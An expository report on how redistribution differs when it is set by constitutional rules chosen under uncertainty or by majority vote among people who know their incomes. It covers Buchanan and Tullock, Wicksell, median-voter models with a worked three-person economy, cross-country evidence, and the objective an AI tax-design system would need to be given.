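# Setting Redistribution by Constitution or by Majority Vote, and the Objective of an AI Tax Designer

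## Two levels of choice and the terms needed to compare them

Redistribution is the use of taxes and public payments to move income from some members of a society to others, usually from richer to poorer. Every democracy does some of it and can decide how much in two ways. Citizens can agree on lasting rules while they are unsure who among them will end up rich or poor, or they can vote on taxes periodically, when each knows what he or she earns. The same people, with the same tastes, may well choose differently in the two settings. Economists and political philosophers have long asked how the choices would differ and which should count. The question is now also practical, because AI systems can search for tax schedules and somebody has to decide what such a system should aim for.

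### Constitutional choice and in-period voting

Constitutional choice is the choice of lasting rules that govern later political decisions. In-period voting is ordinary voting under existing rules by people who know their present incomes. The distinction owes most to the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they use "constitution" broadly to mean any set of rules that people agree on in advance and then act within. They remark that a preface is the constitution of a jointly written book, since it settles who deserves credit for what before either author is tempted to claim too much. By this definition, a tax statute that no party expects to reopen can also serve as a constitution.

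The two levels of choice differ most in how much the choosers know. A voter can use a pay slip to work out roughly what a proposed tax rate for next year would cost him. Nobody can do that sum for a rule that will govern decades of budgets. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock assume that a person choosing such a rule cannot tell whether he will be on the winning or the losing side of any particular later vote. He is still self-interested, but he lacks the information to favour his own group. They compare him to a player who discusses the rules of a game before play begins. No player knows which rule will help him in a given round, so all of them can talk sensibly about which rules would make a good game. Real people face this uncertainty when they make durable rules, and it is usually called the veil of uncertainty. John Harsanyi and John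 Rawls instead used a thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, in which the choosers know nothing about who they are in society.

Real uncertainty of this kind comes largely from how long the decision lasts. A tax rate set for one year applies to a person in one job and one state of health. A rule that stands for forty years applies to the same person through promotions, illness and retirement, and then to their children. The longer a rule lasts and the more cases it covers, the harder it is to say whom it will favour. But the degree of uncertainty varies, and the heir to a large estate can forecast a long way ahead, as can a member of a group that employers shut out of good jobs. Buchanan and Tullock write that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race or religion, where one coalition already holds a clear advantage when the rules are drawn up. Their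 need for some mobility between groups is a large concession for a theory that is to be applied to redistribution, since a person's place in the income scale tends to persist.

The levels also differ in how much agreement they call for. A simple majority normally suffices to pass a tax bill. For constitutional choice Buchanan and Tullock assume unanimity, partly to avoid an endless regress: if a vote selects the voting rule, some earlier vote must have selected the rule for that vote, and so on. Below the constitutional level they see no reason to insist on unanimity, and they describe how a rational person would decide what share of the group must agree before the group can act. That person weighs two costs:

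- External costs are the losses a person expects from decisions that others take against his interests. They fall as the required share rises, and they reach zero at unanimity, because nobody consents to his own loss.
- Decision-making costs are the time and bargaining that agreement takes. They rise with the required share, and very steeply near unanimity, where every holdout can demand most of the gain as the price of a signature.

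The best voting rule minimizes the sum of external costs and decision-making costs, and it varies with the activity. A rational person would want something close to unanimity where the state might confiscate property, but would require much less agreement for routine public services. Buchanan and Tullock gave the simple majority no special standing and saw little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49.

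Actual constitutions can also be amended with well short of unanimous support. Anckar (2004), in *Författningsändring och problemlösning*, a study of 34 states, notes that some countries allow constitutional amendments with a two-thirds parliamentary majority or less, while others require three-fourths. *Rules for Non-Radicals*, an Econlib review of later work in this tradition, calls it an open question whether uncertainty about the future widens agreement enough to make a unanimity requirement workable.

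Uncertainty, durability and broad agreement usually go together, but not always. In 1978 Californians wrote a cap on property taxes, Proposition 13, into their state constitution. The rule was durable, but it needed only a simple majority to pass, and voters knew whether they owned a house. It was a constitutional choice in form, but much closer to in-period voting in what the voters knew. A claim that a constitutional rule deserves respect because people chose it without knowing their own positions is therefore worth checking.

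### Wicksell and consent to taxes

The emphasis on consent comes from an older debate about taxation. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell published an essay on how a parliament could tax justly. In the English translation, *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (Wicksell, 1958), he begins by admitting that the essay contains less a new principle than a method for securing whatever justice is attainable. He objected to ordinary practice because it seems a "blatant injustice" to force people to pay for an activity that does nothing for them or even works against them, a
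 passage Eusepi (2006) uses as an epigraph in *Public finance and welfare*. He proposed that parliament vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass the package only with nearly everyone's consent.

Suppose three people consider a bridge that costs 30. It is worth 5 to the first, 15 to the second and 25 to the third, or 45 in all. If each must pay 10, the first person loses 5 and votes no. If they pay 4, 10 and 16 instead, everyone gains and the bridge passes. If the bridge were worth only 25 in total, no division of the cost could win all three votes. Requiring everyone's consent therefore screens out projects that cost more than they are worth, and it pushes the taxes for the remaining ones towards what each person gets out of them, which economists call the benefit principle.

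Full unanimity would have let any single member block everything. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut (1851-1926)*, Wicksell relaxed the requirement to three quarters or seven eighths because the search for complete agreement would be too burdensome, and he accepted that a few people would sometimes pay for things they did not want.

In its own time, Wicksell's veto for taxpayers was closer to a device for helping the poor than for protecting the rich. Blankart (1998), in *Was Knut Wicksell a conservative or a radical*, points out that Wicksell combined the unanimity requirement with a general franchise and proportional representation. Poor Swedes paid taxes without a proportionate voice in how parliament spent them, and Blankart argues that the whole package would have helped to shift the burden from the poor to the rich. Economists have since drawn quite different lessons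 from Wicksell's essay, and Johnson (2009), in *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule*, traces to it the approaches of both Buchanan and Richard Musgrave, another leading theorist of public finance.

Wicksell's rule gives almost no guidance on how much to redistribute. A transfer that takes 10 from one person and gives it to another fails the test unless the first person wants to give. Wicksell knew this. He held that consent produces just taxes only where the distribution of property is already just, and he treated whether it was just as a separate, prior question.

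Buchanan got round the difficulty by seeking consent to the rule for making decisions instead of to each decision. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* dates his first work on unanimity in taxing and spending to 1949, and describes how the idea of voluntary exchange between two people could be extended to a social contract. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, he and Tullock argue that a person who expects a long series of decisions can compare his gains when he is on the winning side with his losses when he is not. If he expects to gain overall, he has reason to accept a rule that will sometimes go against him. Everyone can make the same calculation, so everyone may consent to a rule that does not require unanimity for later decisions. A person may therefore sincerely agree to a lasting rule and, some years later, vote against a tax bill that the rule allows. Buchanan and Tullock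 address separately whether the rule could include redistribution as a sort of insurance against low income.

### A three-person economy

In an example invented for this report, three people earn 20, 40 and 120. The mean is 60, so the person in the middle earns less than the mean. This is normally true in real countries too, because a few high incomes pull the mean up.

The government runs a tax-and-grant scheme. It taxes every income at the same rate, *t*, and pays the revenue out as an equal grant to everyone. Even with a single rate, this redistributes income, because higher earners pay more tax but get the same grant. At a rate of one third, the lowest earner pays 6.7 and the highest pays 40.

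Some of the money disappears on the way. Economists call this the excess burden of a tax: the loss it causes beyond the revenue it raises. Think of an electrician who would take an extra job for anything over 80 and has an offer of 100. Without a tax she takes it and comes out 20 ahead. At a tax rate of one third she would keep only 66.7, so she stays at home. The government collects nothing from the job, and the gain of 20 is simply gone. In the three-person economy a share *t*/2 of revenue vanishes in this way. Revenue per head is 60*t*, the grant is what remains of it, and a person who earns *y* ends up with

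(1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2) · 60.

At a tax rate of one third, revenue is 20 per head. One sixth of that, 3.3, is lost, which leaves a grant of 16.7. The person who earned 20 keeps 13.3 after tax, and the grant brings the total to 30.

| Tax rate | Grant to each | Final income, earner of 20 | Final income, earner of 40 | Final income, earner of 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 120 | 180 |
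| 1/3 | 16.7 | 30 | 43.3 | 96.7 | 170 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 40 | 66.7 | 140 |

The total falls by 10 at the lower tax rate and by 40 at the higher one. Doubling the rate quadruples the loss, a standard approximation in the theory of taxation. The example is otherwise cruder, because it keeps earnings before tax the same at every rate and takes the whole loss out of the grant. Under a real tax, part of the loss would appear as lower earnings. The fraction *t*/2 is also an assumption, and a smaller one would reduce the loss from redistribution.

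### Utility, risk and social welfare

One common reason to accept a smaller total for a more even division is declining marginal utility. Economists use "utility" to mean how well off a person is by their own judgment, and the claim is that each additional unit of income adds less to it than the unit before. If utility is the square root of income, for example, moving 10 from the person with 120 to the person with 20 reduces the first person's utility by about 0.47 units and raises the second's by about 1.01.

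Risk aversion is a preference for a certain income over a gamble with the same average. An even chance of 20 or 120 averages 70, but a person with the square-root utility function who cares about average utility would accept a certain income of about 59.5 instead. Economists often use the same curve to represent both a person's taste for safety and the amount of good that money does them. These are not obviously the same thing, and some disputes about choice behind a veil depend on the difference.

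Neither idea determines which row of the table is best for the three people together. Under Vilfredo Pareto's cautious test, economists approve a change only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The test does not settle whether to move from no tax to a rate of one third, because the highest earner would lose. To go further, economists use a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for a society from the incomes or utilities of its members. A formula that adds up the three incomes ranks the untaxed outcome first, while one that gives enough additional weight to gains for poorer people ranks a taxed outcome first. Economists call the size of that additional weight the formula's inequality aversion and write it as ε (epsilon). In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock regard any such function as an ethical ranking that does not come from the individuals'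 own choices, and they see an advantage in the constitutional approach because it does not need one.

When people hand the design of taxes to someone else, it becomes hard to avoid choosing an objective. In *Public Finance in Democratic Process* (1966), Buchanan observed that patients let doctors decide for them because both understand the goal, good health, and can measure it fairly well. He thought that in politics people disagree about the goal itself and, except in emergencies such as war, have no good reason to leave the final decision to experts. An AI tax designer searches for the tax schedule that scores best on a stated objective, usually a social welfare function applied to a simulated population. Somebody has to supply that objective before the system can run, because without it no schedule scores higher than any other.

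## Majority voting over taxes once incomes are known

A majority vote on taxes does not need a social welfare function. Each person in the three-person economy knows what they earn and votes for the tax rate that leaves them with the most money. Under a tax-and-grant scheme, the winning rate is the one preferred by the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ranked by the tax rate they prefer.

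### The rate each voter wants

The earner of 40 gains from the first percentage point of tax. It costs him 0.4 and raises 0.6 per head, because mean income is 60. Almost none of that is lost, so his grant rises by nearly 0.6. Each further point costs him another 0.4 but adds slightly less to the grant than the one before, because the excess burden grows with the rate. At a rate *t*, one more point adds 0.6 × (1 − *t*). He prefers a rate of one third, where that gain has fallen to 0.4.

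The same reasoning works for any income. The slope of final income, (1 − *t*)*y* + (*t* − *t*²/2) · 60, with respect to *t* is −*y* + 60(1 − *t*), and setting it to zero gives the best rate for a person who earns *y*:

*t* = 1 − *y*/60.

The earner of 20 therefore wants a tax rate of two thirds, and the earner of 40 wants one third. For the earner of 120, the formula gives minus one, which would mean a subsidy to earnings, funded by an equal charge on everyone. The scheme does not allow negative rates, so she votes for zero, as would anyone who earns more than the mean.

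These preferences have a single peak. Each additional point of tax costs a given voter the same amount, but its benefit shrinks steadily as the rate rises, so the voter's final income rises up to their best rate and falls beyond it. If two proposals lie on the same side of that rate, the voter always prefers the nearer one.

### Why the median voter's rate wins

Suppose voters choose between tax rates of one half and one third. The earner of 20 would have 32.5 instead of 30 under the higher rate and votes for it. The earner of 40 would drop from 43.3 to 42.5 and the earner of 120 from 96.7 to 82.5, so the higher rate loses by two votes to one. A rate of one sixth also loses to one third. The earner of 120 prefers it, but the earner of 20 would fall to 25.8 and the earner of 40 to 42.5, so both vote against it.

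The median voter's preferred rate, one third, beats every other rate in a pairwise vote. Everyone who wants less tax than he does joins him against a higher rate, and everyone who wants more joins him against a lower one. Either group forms a majority with him. The argument comes from Harold Hotelling's 1929 work on competing firms and Anthony Downs's 1957 work on political parties. It requires that people vote on a single rate, because if each person had a separate tax, two of the three voters could always gain by outvoting the third.

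The winning rate is the one an official would choose if told to maximize the final income of the earner of 40 and ignore the other two, which would be an odd instruction and one that nobody gave. Each voter has one vote, regardless of how much they gain or lose. Raising the tax rate from zero to one third gives the earner of 40 an additional 3.3 and costs the highest earner 23.3. The other two voters are both unhappy with the result, because one wants a higher rate and the other wants a lower one.

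### Romer and Roberts on when the result holds

Preferences in the three-person economy are single-peaked partly because earnings there never change. If people can choose how much to work, their preferences may have a second peak. A shop assistant, for example, might prefer a modest tax and lose from any higher rate while she works. At some rate, she becomes better off quitting and living on the grant. Above that rate, she gains from any tax increase that still enlarges the grant. She therefore likes a moderately high rate less than either a low or a very high one, so the argument about nearer and farther proposals does not hold for her.

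Romer (1975), in *Individual welfare, majority voting, and the properties of a linear income tax*, studied this problem for a proportional tax that also had to fund a given amount of government spending. Kevin Roberts (1977), in *Voting over Income Tax Schedules*, then showed that the median voter can be decisive even when preferences are not single-peaked, provided that the ranking of people by income stays the same whatever tax rate and grant the government chooses. A high tax may lead everyone to work less, as long as it doesn't change that ranking.

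The condition works because it makes every vote split the electorate at one point in the income ranking. If someone is indifferent between a low-tax and a high-tax package, everyone poorer prefers the high-tax one and everyone richer prefers the low-tax one. In the three-person economy, the dividing income is 60 times one minus the average of the two rates. In a vote between rates of one third and one half, it is 35, so only the earner of 20 supports the higher rate. Between one sixth and one third, it is 45, and two people support the higher rate. The voter with the median income is always in the majority.

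### Work incentives as the limit on redistribution

In the three-person economy, the majority earns less than the mean and would tax away everything above it if taxes caused no loss. The grant would then be 60*t*, so the earner of 40 would gain more from each point of tax than he paid, and he would vote for a rate of 100 per cent. All three would end up with 60. The idea that a wide franchise leads to redistribution goes back at least to Tocqueville. Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, object that nothing in the simple form of this idea stops the majority from equalizing incomes completely.

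In Meltzer and Richard's model, redistribution is limited by people's decisions about work. Everyone has a certain productivity and divides a fixed amount of time between work and leisure. A higher tax and a larger grant reduce mean income because some people cut their hours and others stop working and live on the grant. Voters take this into account. Romer and Roberts had taken the government's budget as given, whereas Meltzer and Richard let the vote determine how much the government redistributes. They also derived Roberts's condition, that more productive people earn at least as much as less productive ones at every tax rate, from the assumption that people choose to consume more when they become richer.

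The decisive voter's best rate satisfies

*ȳ* + *t* · (d*ȳ*/d*t*) = *y*ᵈ,

where *ȳ* is mean income and *y*ᵈ the decisive voter's own income. The right-hand side is what a small increase in the tax rate costs this voter. The left-hand side is what it adds to the grant, after allowing for the fall in everybody's earnings. The earner of 40 made the same comparison above, with the loss taken out of the grant instead of out of earnings.

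The tax rate chosen by majority vote lies between two extremes. A decisive voter who does not work cares only about the size of the grant and picks the rate that maximizes it. That rate is below 100 per cent because raising the tax beyond some point reduces revenue. A decisive voter of average productivity gains nothing from an equal grant and votes for no tax.

Between the extremes, Meltzer and Richard solve for the rate in terms of *m*, the ratio of mean income to the decisive voter's income:

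*t* = (*m* − 1 + *a*) / (*m* − 1 + *a* + *m* · *b*).

Here *b* is the percentage by which mean income rises when people keep one per cent more of each unit they earn. The corresponding response to a larger grant is *a*, which is normally negative because people then work less. In the three-person economy *m* is 60/40, or 1.5. If *a* is zero, a weak work response of *b* = 0.25 gives a tax rate of 57 per cent, and a strong one of *b* = 1 gives 25 per cent. How much a majority redistributes therefore depends heavily on the work response, which has nothing to do with politics. If *a* and *b* stay constant, a larger *m* always means a higher tax. Without that assumption the conclusion is weaker, though Meltzer and Richard expect it to hold for small changes in the responses.

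The theory was meant to explain why governments had grown. When only people with property could vote, the decisive voter was rich. Each extension of the franchise gave the decisive vote to someone with a lower income, and taxes rose. In the three-person economy, the tax rate would be zero if only the highest earner could vote and one third if everyone could. Meltzer and Richard argue that growing numbers of pensioners had a similar effect, because retired people benefit from wage taxes they no longer pay.

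### What the vote does not respond to

When everyone can vote and does, the decisive voter is the person with the median income. If the excess burden is as assumed in the three-person economy, the winning tax rate is one minus the ratio of median to mean income, so it depends on no other feature of the income distribution. The table compares four economies with the same mean income, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal and approaches 100 when one person has all the income.

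| Incomes | Mean | Median | Gini before tax | Rate chosen by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 120 | 60 | 40 | 37 | 1/3 |
| 35, 40, 105 | 60 | 40 | 26 | 1/3 |
| 20, 60, 100 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 20, 30, 130 | 60 | 30 | 41 | 1/2 |

The lowest income affects the majority's choice only through its effect on the mean. The economy in the second row is much more equal than the first, and its lowest earner is far less needy, but the vote has the same result. The third economy is more unequal than the second and does not redistribute at all, although one person there earns only a third of the mean.

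The tax rate a voter wants depends on the size of the excess burden. If the share of revenue lost were a quarter of *t* instead of half of *t*, the earner of 40 would want a rate of two thirds, twice as high as before. A comparison of two countries therefore tests the theory only if the same tax rate causes roughly the same excess burden in both.

### Evidence on the gap between mean and median

Meltzer and Richard published their prediction in 1981 without testing it. They tested it on American data two years later, and other researchers have tested it since. The results of the most direct recent test, *Testing Theories of Redistribution* by Huber, Machtei and Stephens (2023), go against the prediction. They assembled 504 annual observations from 21 rich democracies between 1969 and 2019, most of them from after 2000, and excluded households with elderly members so that pensions would not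 distort the results. For each country and year, they divided mean household income before taxes and transfers by the median. They measured redistribution as the percentage by which taxes and transfers reduced the Gini coefficient.

Governments redistributed less where the gap was wider. The relationship was negative and highly significant in every model, with or without controls for unemployment, immigration, trade, voter turnout and political institutions. It also held when the generosity of sickness and unemployment benefits replaced redistribution as the outcome. This second measure is useful because a rise in unemployment can increase measured redistribution, but not benefit generosity, without any change in the law. Union membership and the long-run strength of left-wing parties in government were much better predictors, and together they accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in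 redistribution.

Huber and colleagues conclude that unequal incomes produce unequal political influence, through campaign money, lobbying and low participation among the poor. Their data fit that explanation but do not establish it, because most of the variation is between countries and they did not control for fixed national differences. They left these in because they consider them part of what the theories should explain. But a lasting trait of the Nordic countries, for example, could both narrow pay differences and sustain a generous welfare state without any voter reacting to inequality.

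Poorer countries show a similar pattern. *Income Redistribution Around the Globe* (Enami and Lustig, 2025) uses 100 observations from 77 countries, more than nine tenths of them from low- and middle-income countries. It measures equality by the ratio of the income of the middle two tenths of the population to that of the top tenth, which averages 47 per cent and ranges from 16 per cent in South Africa to 85 per cent in Belarus. Where the estimates were statistically significant, a ratio one percentage point higher, meaning a more equal distribution, was associated with 0.07 to 0.10 Gini points more redistribution. A ratio ten points higher would then go with 0.7 to 1 Gini point more. That is sizeable, because direct taxes and transfers lower the Gini coefficient in these countries by an average of only 2.7 points if pensions count as income and 5.3 if they count as transfers. However, about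 40 per cent of the observations come from countries that are not democracies, to which a theory of majority voting hardly applies.

Other researchers report the opposite. Woo (2022), in *The long-run determinants of redistribution*, studied 47 countries from 1967 to 2014 and found that each additional Gini point of inequality before taxes is associated with about half a point more redistribution. The relationship also appears within countries over time. At first sight, this strongly supports the median-voter theory.

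However, such studies measure redistribution as the Gini coefficient before taxes minus the one after, and then use the Gini coefficient before taxes as the explanatory variable, so the same number appears on both sides of the equation. Jantti, Pirttilä and Rönkkö (2020), in *The Determinants of Redistribution Around The World*, warn that mechanical links of this kind can cause large biases. Enami and Lustig avoided using the Gini coefficient as an explanatory variable for this reason.

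The first two economies in the table show how the bias can arise. Both have a tax rate of one third. In the first, the tax and grant lower the Gini coefficient from 37.0 to 26.1, a reduction of 10.9 points. In the second, they lower it from 25.9 to 18.3, a reduction of 7.6 points. Each additional point of initial inequality goes with about 0.3 points more redistribution, although the two economies have the same tax law and the same median voter. Some of Woo's half a point could come from this effect. The effect cannot explain all of Woo's results, because Woo also found a positive link when measuring redistribution as a percentage of initial inequality, and that percentage is the same in both economies.

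But Woo's results cast doubt on voting as the cause, because redistribution rises with inequality about as much in non-democracies as in democracies. If majority voting were responsible, the link should be much stronger in democracies. The broader claim that giving people the vote increases redistribution also looks doubtful outside rich countries. Parsons and Naghshpour (2025) followed 126 countries from 1988 to 2021 and found that, outside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, more democratic regimes redistributed less.

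The theory has more support in studies that test the influence of the middle class more directly. In *One Dollar, One Vote*, Karabarbounis studied a panel of OECD countries, controlling for many other determinants of redistribution. When the middle class became richer relative to the mean, redistribution fell, as the formula for the median voter's rate implies. But it also fell when the rich became richer relative to the mean, and it rose when the poor did. Neither should happen if only the median voter counts. Karabarbounis proposes that a group's political weight grows with its income, so policy moves towards the preferences of whichever group is gaining.

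In the United States, Boskin, Elnahal and Zhang (2024), in *The Effect of Inequality on Redistribution*, used a quarter-century of state and federal data to estimate how final incomes change when a share of market income moves from one fifth of the population to another. Taxes and transfers offset the shift most for the middle fifth. The middle fifth also tended to benefit from shifts between other groups, and Boskin and colleagues write of a "greedy median voter". This is decent evidence that the middle has special influence. It is weaker evidence for the tax-and-grant model, because a single tax rate offsets the same proportion of everyone's gains and losses, so the middle's advantage must come from more instruments than one rate and one grant.

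The model could still hold if the decisive voter is often not the person with the median income. If poor people vote less in unequal countries, the median voter may earn close to the mean, and the model then implies low redistribution. Turnout had the largest effect of the variables whose effect sizes Huber and colleagues compared, and higher turnout went with more redistribution. But a larger gap between mean and median income still went with less redistribution after they controlled for turnout. Their measure covers only the overall share of people who voted, so it could miss differences in who stays at home. Accounting for those differences would require a separate estimate of the decisive voter in each country, which would make the theory much harder to test.

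On balance, the evidence is against using the mean–median gap to predict which countries will redistribute more. This does not affect the derivation, which concerns what well-informed people who care only about their own incomes would choose if they all voted on a single tax rate. In the three-person economy, they would choose a rate of one third, which can be compared with the rate the same people would choose before they knew their incomes. Any difference would show the effect of knowing one's income under these assumptions. It would not show that actual parliaments redistribute too little or too much, because unions, parties and money also influence them.

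## Buchanan and Tullock on redistribution as income insurance

The majority in the three-person economy chooses a rate of one third already knowing what they earn. In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock ask what equally self-interested people would agree to before they knew their incomes. They argue in chapter 13, *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, that such people might want redistribution for much the same reason that they want fire insurance, but would be wary of letting a majority decide how much to redistribute.

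### Uncertainty and the cost of a voting rule

Both parts of the answer depend on the veil of uncertainty. Berggren (2012), in *The Calculus of Consent at 50*, quotes a 1987 passage in which Buchanan calls this veil only partial. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock defend the assumption by listing the conditions that must hold for a person to rig a rule in his own favour. He would have to foresee which issues will arise and how the best general rule would settle them. Some of those results would have to hurt him, and he would have to know of another rule that treats him better. His gains from that rule on those issues would have to exceed his losses from it on all the others, and everyone else would have to accept it.

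A landowner who wants the constitution to require a nine-tenths vote for any tax on land easily meets most of these conditions. Buchanan and Tullock concede that people often can foresee issues and results in this way. Their argument relies on the last two conditions, and in the landowner's case only on the last, because his rule does him little harm elsewhere. The others would refuse the rule, but they can do so only if adopting the constitution requires everyone's consent, which is rare in practice.

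A person who cannot foresee which side he will be on chooses a voting rule by adding up external costs and decision-making costs. External costs are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a town where any resident can order street repairs at public expense. Suppose the town has five residents, and a repair costs 10, split equally, but is worth only 4 to the person who lives on that street. He gains 2 by ordering it, and the other four lose 8 in total. When all five do this, each pays 10 in taxes for a repair worth 4 to him.

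Requiring more votes prevents some of this waste but makes agreement slower. With invented figures for a group of five, the costs to one member might look like this:

| Votes required | External costs | Decision-making costs | Sum | Sum if external costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 61 | 121 |
| 2 | 35 | 4 | 39 | 74 |
| 3 | 18 | 10 | 28 | 46 |
| 4 | 7 | 24 | 31 | 38 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

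A rule of three votes gives the lowest sum here, and a rule of four does if the external costs double. The member must also compare the sum with what he would lose if the government stayed out. If that loss is 35, he will give the activity to the government under a rule of three or four votes, but not under a rule of two or five. How much he wants the government to do therefore depends on how it makes decisions. It also depends on what kind of law it can pass. Laws that treat everyone alike leave less room for one group to exploit another, so a person can safely accept a smaller majority for them.

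### Why people might agree to redistribution in advance

In chapter 13, Buchanan and Tullock assume that people can freely buy one another's votes with what they call side payments. The four residents who stand to lose 8 from a street repair could pay the fifth 3 to drop it, so wasteful projects disappear under any voting rule. Only pure transfers remain, in which one person's loss is another's gain. Someone behind a veil of uncertainty doesn't know which side of these transfers he will be on, so he expects his gains and losses to cancel out. Since collective decisions also take time and effort, he seems to do best by keeping the government out of redistribution altogether.

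Yet almost every society redistributes, and Buchanan and Tullock explain this by declining marginal utility. A person gains more utility from receiving a sum when he is poor than he loses from paying the same sum when he is rich. Someone with square-root utility who earns 120 in one decade and 20 in the next has utilities of 10.95 and 4.47, or 15.4 in total. If he could move 50 from the good decade to the bad one, he would have 70 in each and a total utility of 16.7.

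He could do this alone by saving if he knew the good decade would come first. But the bad one may come first, or every decade may be bad, and then he has nothing to save. He needs insurance that takes money from him if his life goes well and pays him if it does not. Buchanan and Tullock give several reasons why he cannot buy it. Few people start with enough wealth to pay for insurance on a lifetime's income, and no firm could enforce a contract that claims part of a customer's earnings for forty years. Customers could also change their behaviour to increase their claims, which economists call moral hazard. If a policy tops up low earnings to 60, someone who earns 50 has no reason to take an extra shift.

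A compulsory public scheme deals with the first two difficulties, because people pay through taxes as they earn and the state can collect them. It also deals with a third, which economists call adverse selection. Suppose that a firm offers the members of the three-person economy, early in life, a guaranteed income of 60 in return for whatever they go on to earn. If the future earner of 120 can guess her prospects, she declines. The other two will earn 30 on average, so the firm can now promise only 30, and the earner of 40 leaves as well. Compulsion prevents this by keeping the high earner in. Whether she has consented to the scheme depends on whether she agreed before or after she could guess her prospects.

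Compulsion does not reduce moral hazard. A person whose income the state tops up has the same reason to skip an extra shift as a person with private insurance. Buchanan and Tullock admit this, and reply only that people may accept the loss more readily if they know that everyone belongs to the scheme. That is a reasonable point about fairness, but moral hazard still limits how much insurance is worth having from either a public or a private scheme, and so gives no reason to prefer the public one. In the three-person economy, the excess burden also limits how much insurance is worth having. At a tax rate of 10 per cent, only 5 per cent of the revenue is lost, so a cautious person would still want some insurance. The case is weaker if the government already taxes heavily for other purposes, because even the first additional point of tax then causes a larger loss.

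Buchanan and Tullock compare the agreement to one between two hunters. Before setting out, each may see that his prospects are best if they agree on a rule for sharing the catch. Without a rule, the one who kills most of the game will probably credit his own skill and not want to give up the share he would have agreed to that morning. The argument could fail if both men know that one of them is the better shot, because he then has a good reason to refuse equal shares. Even if they do agree, somebody has to make the lucky hunter keep the bargain after the hunt.

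### Whether people are uncertain enough

Incomes persist, so many people are in the same position as the better shot. Over a long run of votes on roads, schools and tariffs, a person may win about as often as he loses. But a high earner is likely to lose nearly every vote to increase redistribution. *Majority Rule Determination and Uncertainty Aversion* (Papini, 2023), a review of research on how people choose voting rules, distinguishes two meanings of uncertainty. In the first, people have no idea what role they will play in society. In the second, they know their roles but expect the same chances as everyone else of doing well or badly. A dentist who is sure she will always be a dentist is uncertain in the second sense if new laws help dentists as often as they hurt them. But she isn't uncertain in that sense about redistribution, because she can expect to be a net payer for most of her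 life.

Agreement does not require complete uncertainty, though. Suppose that a person in the three-person economy expects to earn *μ* but is unsure of it, and would give up *k*/2 of her expected income to escape all the risk. A tax at rate *t* shrinks the spread of her possible incomes to 1 − *t* of what it was. If the cost of risk to her falls with the square of that spread, she wants the rate that maximizes

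(1 − *t*)*μ* + (*t* − *t*²/2) · 60 − (1 − *t*)² · *k*/2,

which is

*t* = 1 − *μ*/(60 + *k*).

If she knows her income, *k* is zero, and the formula is the same as for voters in the previous section. With *k* = 20, a person who expects to earn 50 wants a rate of 37.5 per cent, one who expects 60 wants 25 per cent, and one who expects 70 wants 12.5 per cent. The person who expects 70 also expects to pay in more than she takes out, as most people do when they insure a house. All three prefer a rate of 20 per cent to no redistribution, so they could agree on it unanimously. Someone who expected to earn 90 would refuse any rate above zero. People behind an imperfect veil can therefore agree on some redistribution if their expected incomes are close enough, and the more they dislike risk, the further apart those incomes can be.

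People at the constitutional stage may still disagree about how much redistribution they want. Buchanan and Tullock write elsewhere in the book that nobody at that stage has an identifiable interest of the ordinary kind. Papini objects that people must have some such interest, or they would have no reason to prefer one rule to another, and that they know their own attitude to risk. Among people who all expect to earn 60, one with *k* = 10 wants a rate of 14 per cent and one with *k* = 60 wants 50 per cent. They would have to bargain even if none of them knew anything about their future income.

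Berggren describes a further source of disagreement, which Buchanan identified in later work with Viktor Vanberg. A person's preference for a rule combines an interest, which is what the person wants to happen, with a theory about what the rule will do. Two equally cautious people may want different tax rates because they disagree about how much taxes discourage work. Buchanan and Tullock expected discussion to narrow disagreements of this kind, since neither side benefits from being wrong. That seems plausible for factual questions, but discussion will not change how cautious a person is.

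In *Defining Citizenship*, the economist Dennis Mueller models the drafters of a constitution as uncertain of their future identities, so each chooses the constitution that maximizes the expected utility of all future citizens. Mueller's *The Importance of Uncertainty in a Two-Stage Theory of Constitutions* (2001) has the drafters decide which actions to allow, compel or ban at the later stage. The kind of uncertainty they face determines which bans and duties they write into the constitution, which they leave to the legislature, and what voting rule the legislature should use.

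If drafters know how many people an action will help and harm and by how much, but not which group they will be in, they can work out whether the action is worthwhile and settle the matter in the constitution. If they do not know how many people it will help, they have reason to leave the decision to a later vote, which will reveal the number. A simple majority is then the right test when each winner gains as much as each loser loses. If each loss is three times as large as each gain, the action is worthwhile only when more than three quarters are in favour. Simple majority therefore does have a special status, contrary to what Buchanan and Tullock thought, but only for issues with roughly equal stakes on both sides. Redistribution often does not meet that condition, because taking a large sum from a few people and spreading it over many makes each loss much larger than each gain.

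In *The constitution as a utilitarian contract*, Mueller calls Buchanan and Tullock's theory both positive and normative, meaning that it is supposed to explain and judge actual constitutions. It can explain them only if real drafters were uncertain of their interests, and the historical evidence discussed later puts that in some doubt. The theory can still judge constitutions by whether people would have agreed to them if they had been uncertain. But that agreement is hypothetical, and much of the appeal of the veil of uncertainty was that it described real people.

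### Why a majority might take too much

Buchanan and Tullock's distrust of majorities starts from the fact that voters under an existing constitution can see their own interests more clearly than people choosing one, which they restate in *The Structure of the Models*. In *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, they suppose that a constitution lets a simple majority transfer income as it likes. The members of a winning coalition count what they receive as a benefit, while the minority pays the whole cost, so the members have no reason to stop at the amount they would once have chosen as insurance. Buchanan and Tullock are certain that redistribution will then go "too far".

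The Pareto test cannot define when redistribution goes "too far", because every transfer has a loser. Buchanan and Tullock instead compare the resulting amount of redistribution with the amount everyone could have agreed on at the constitutional stage. They argue that this standard does not require comparing different people's utility in the usual sense, because each chooser compares his own utility in good and bad periods of his life, as people do when they save or buy insurance.

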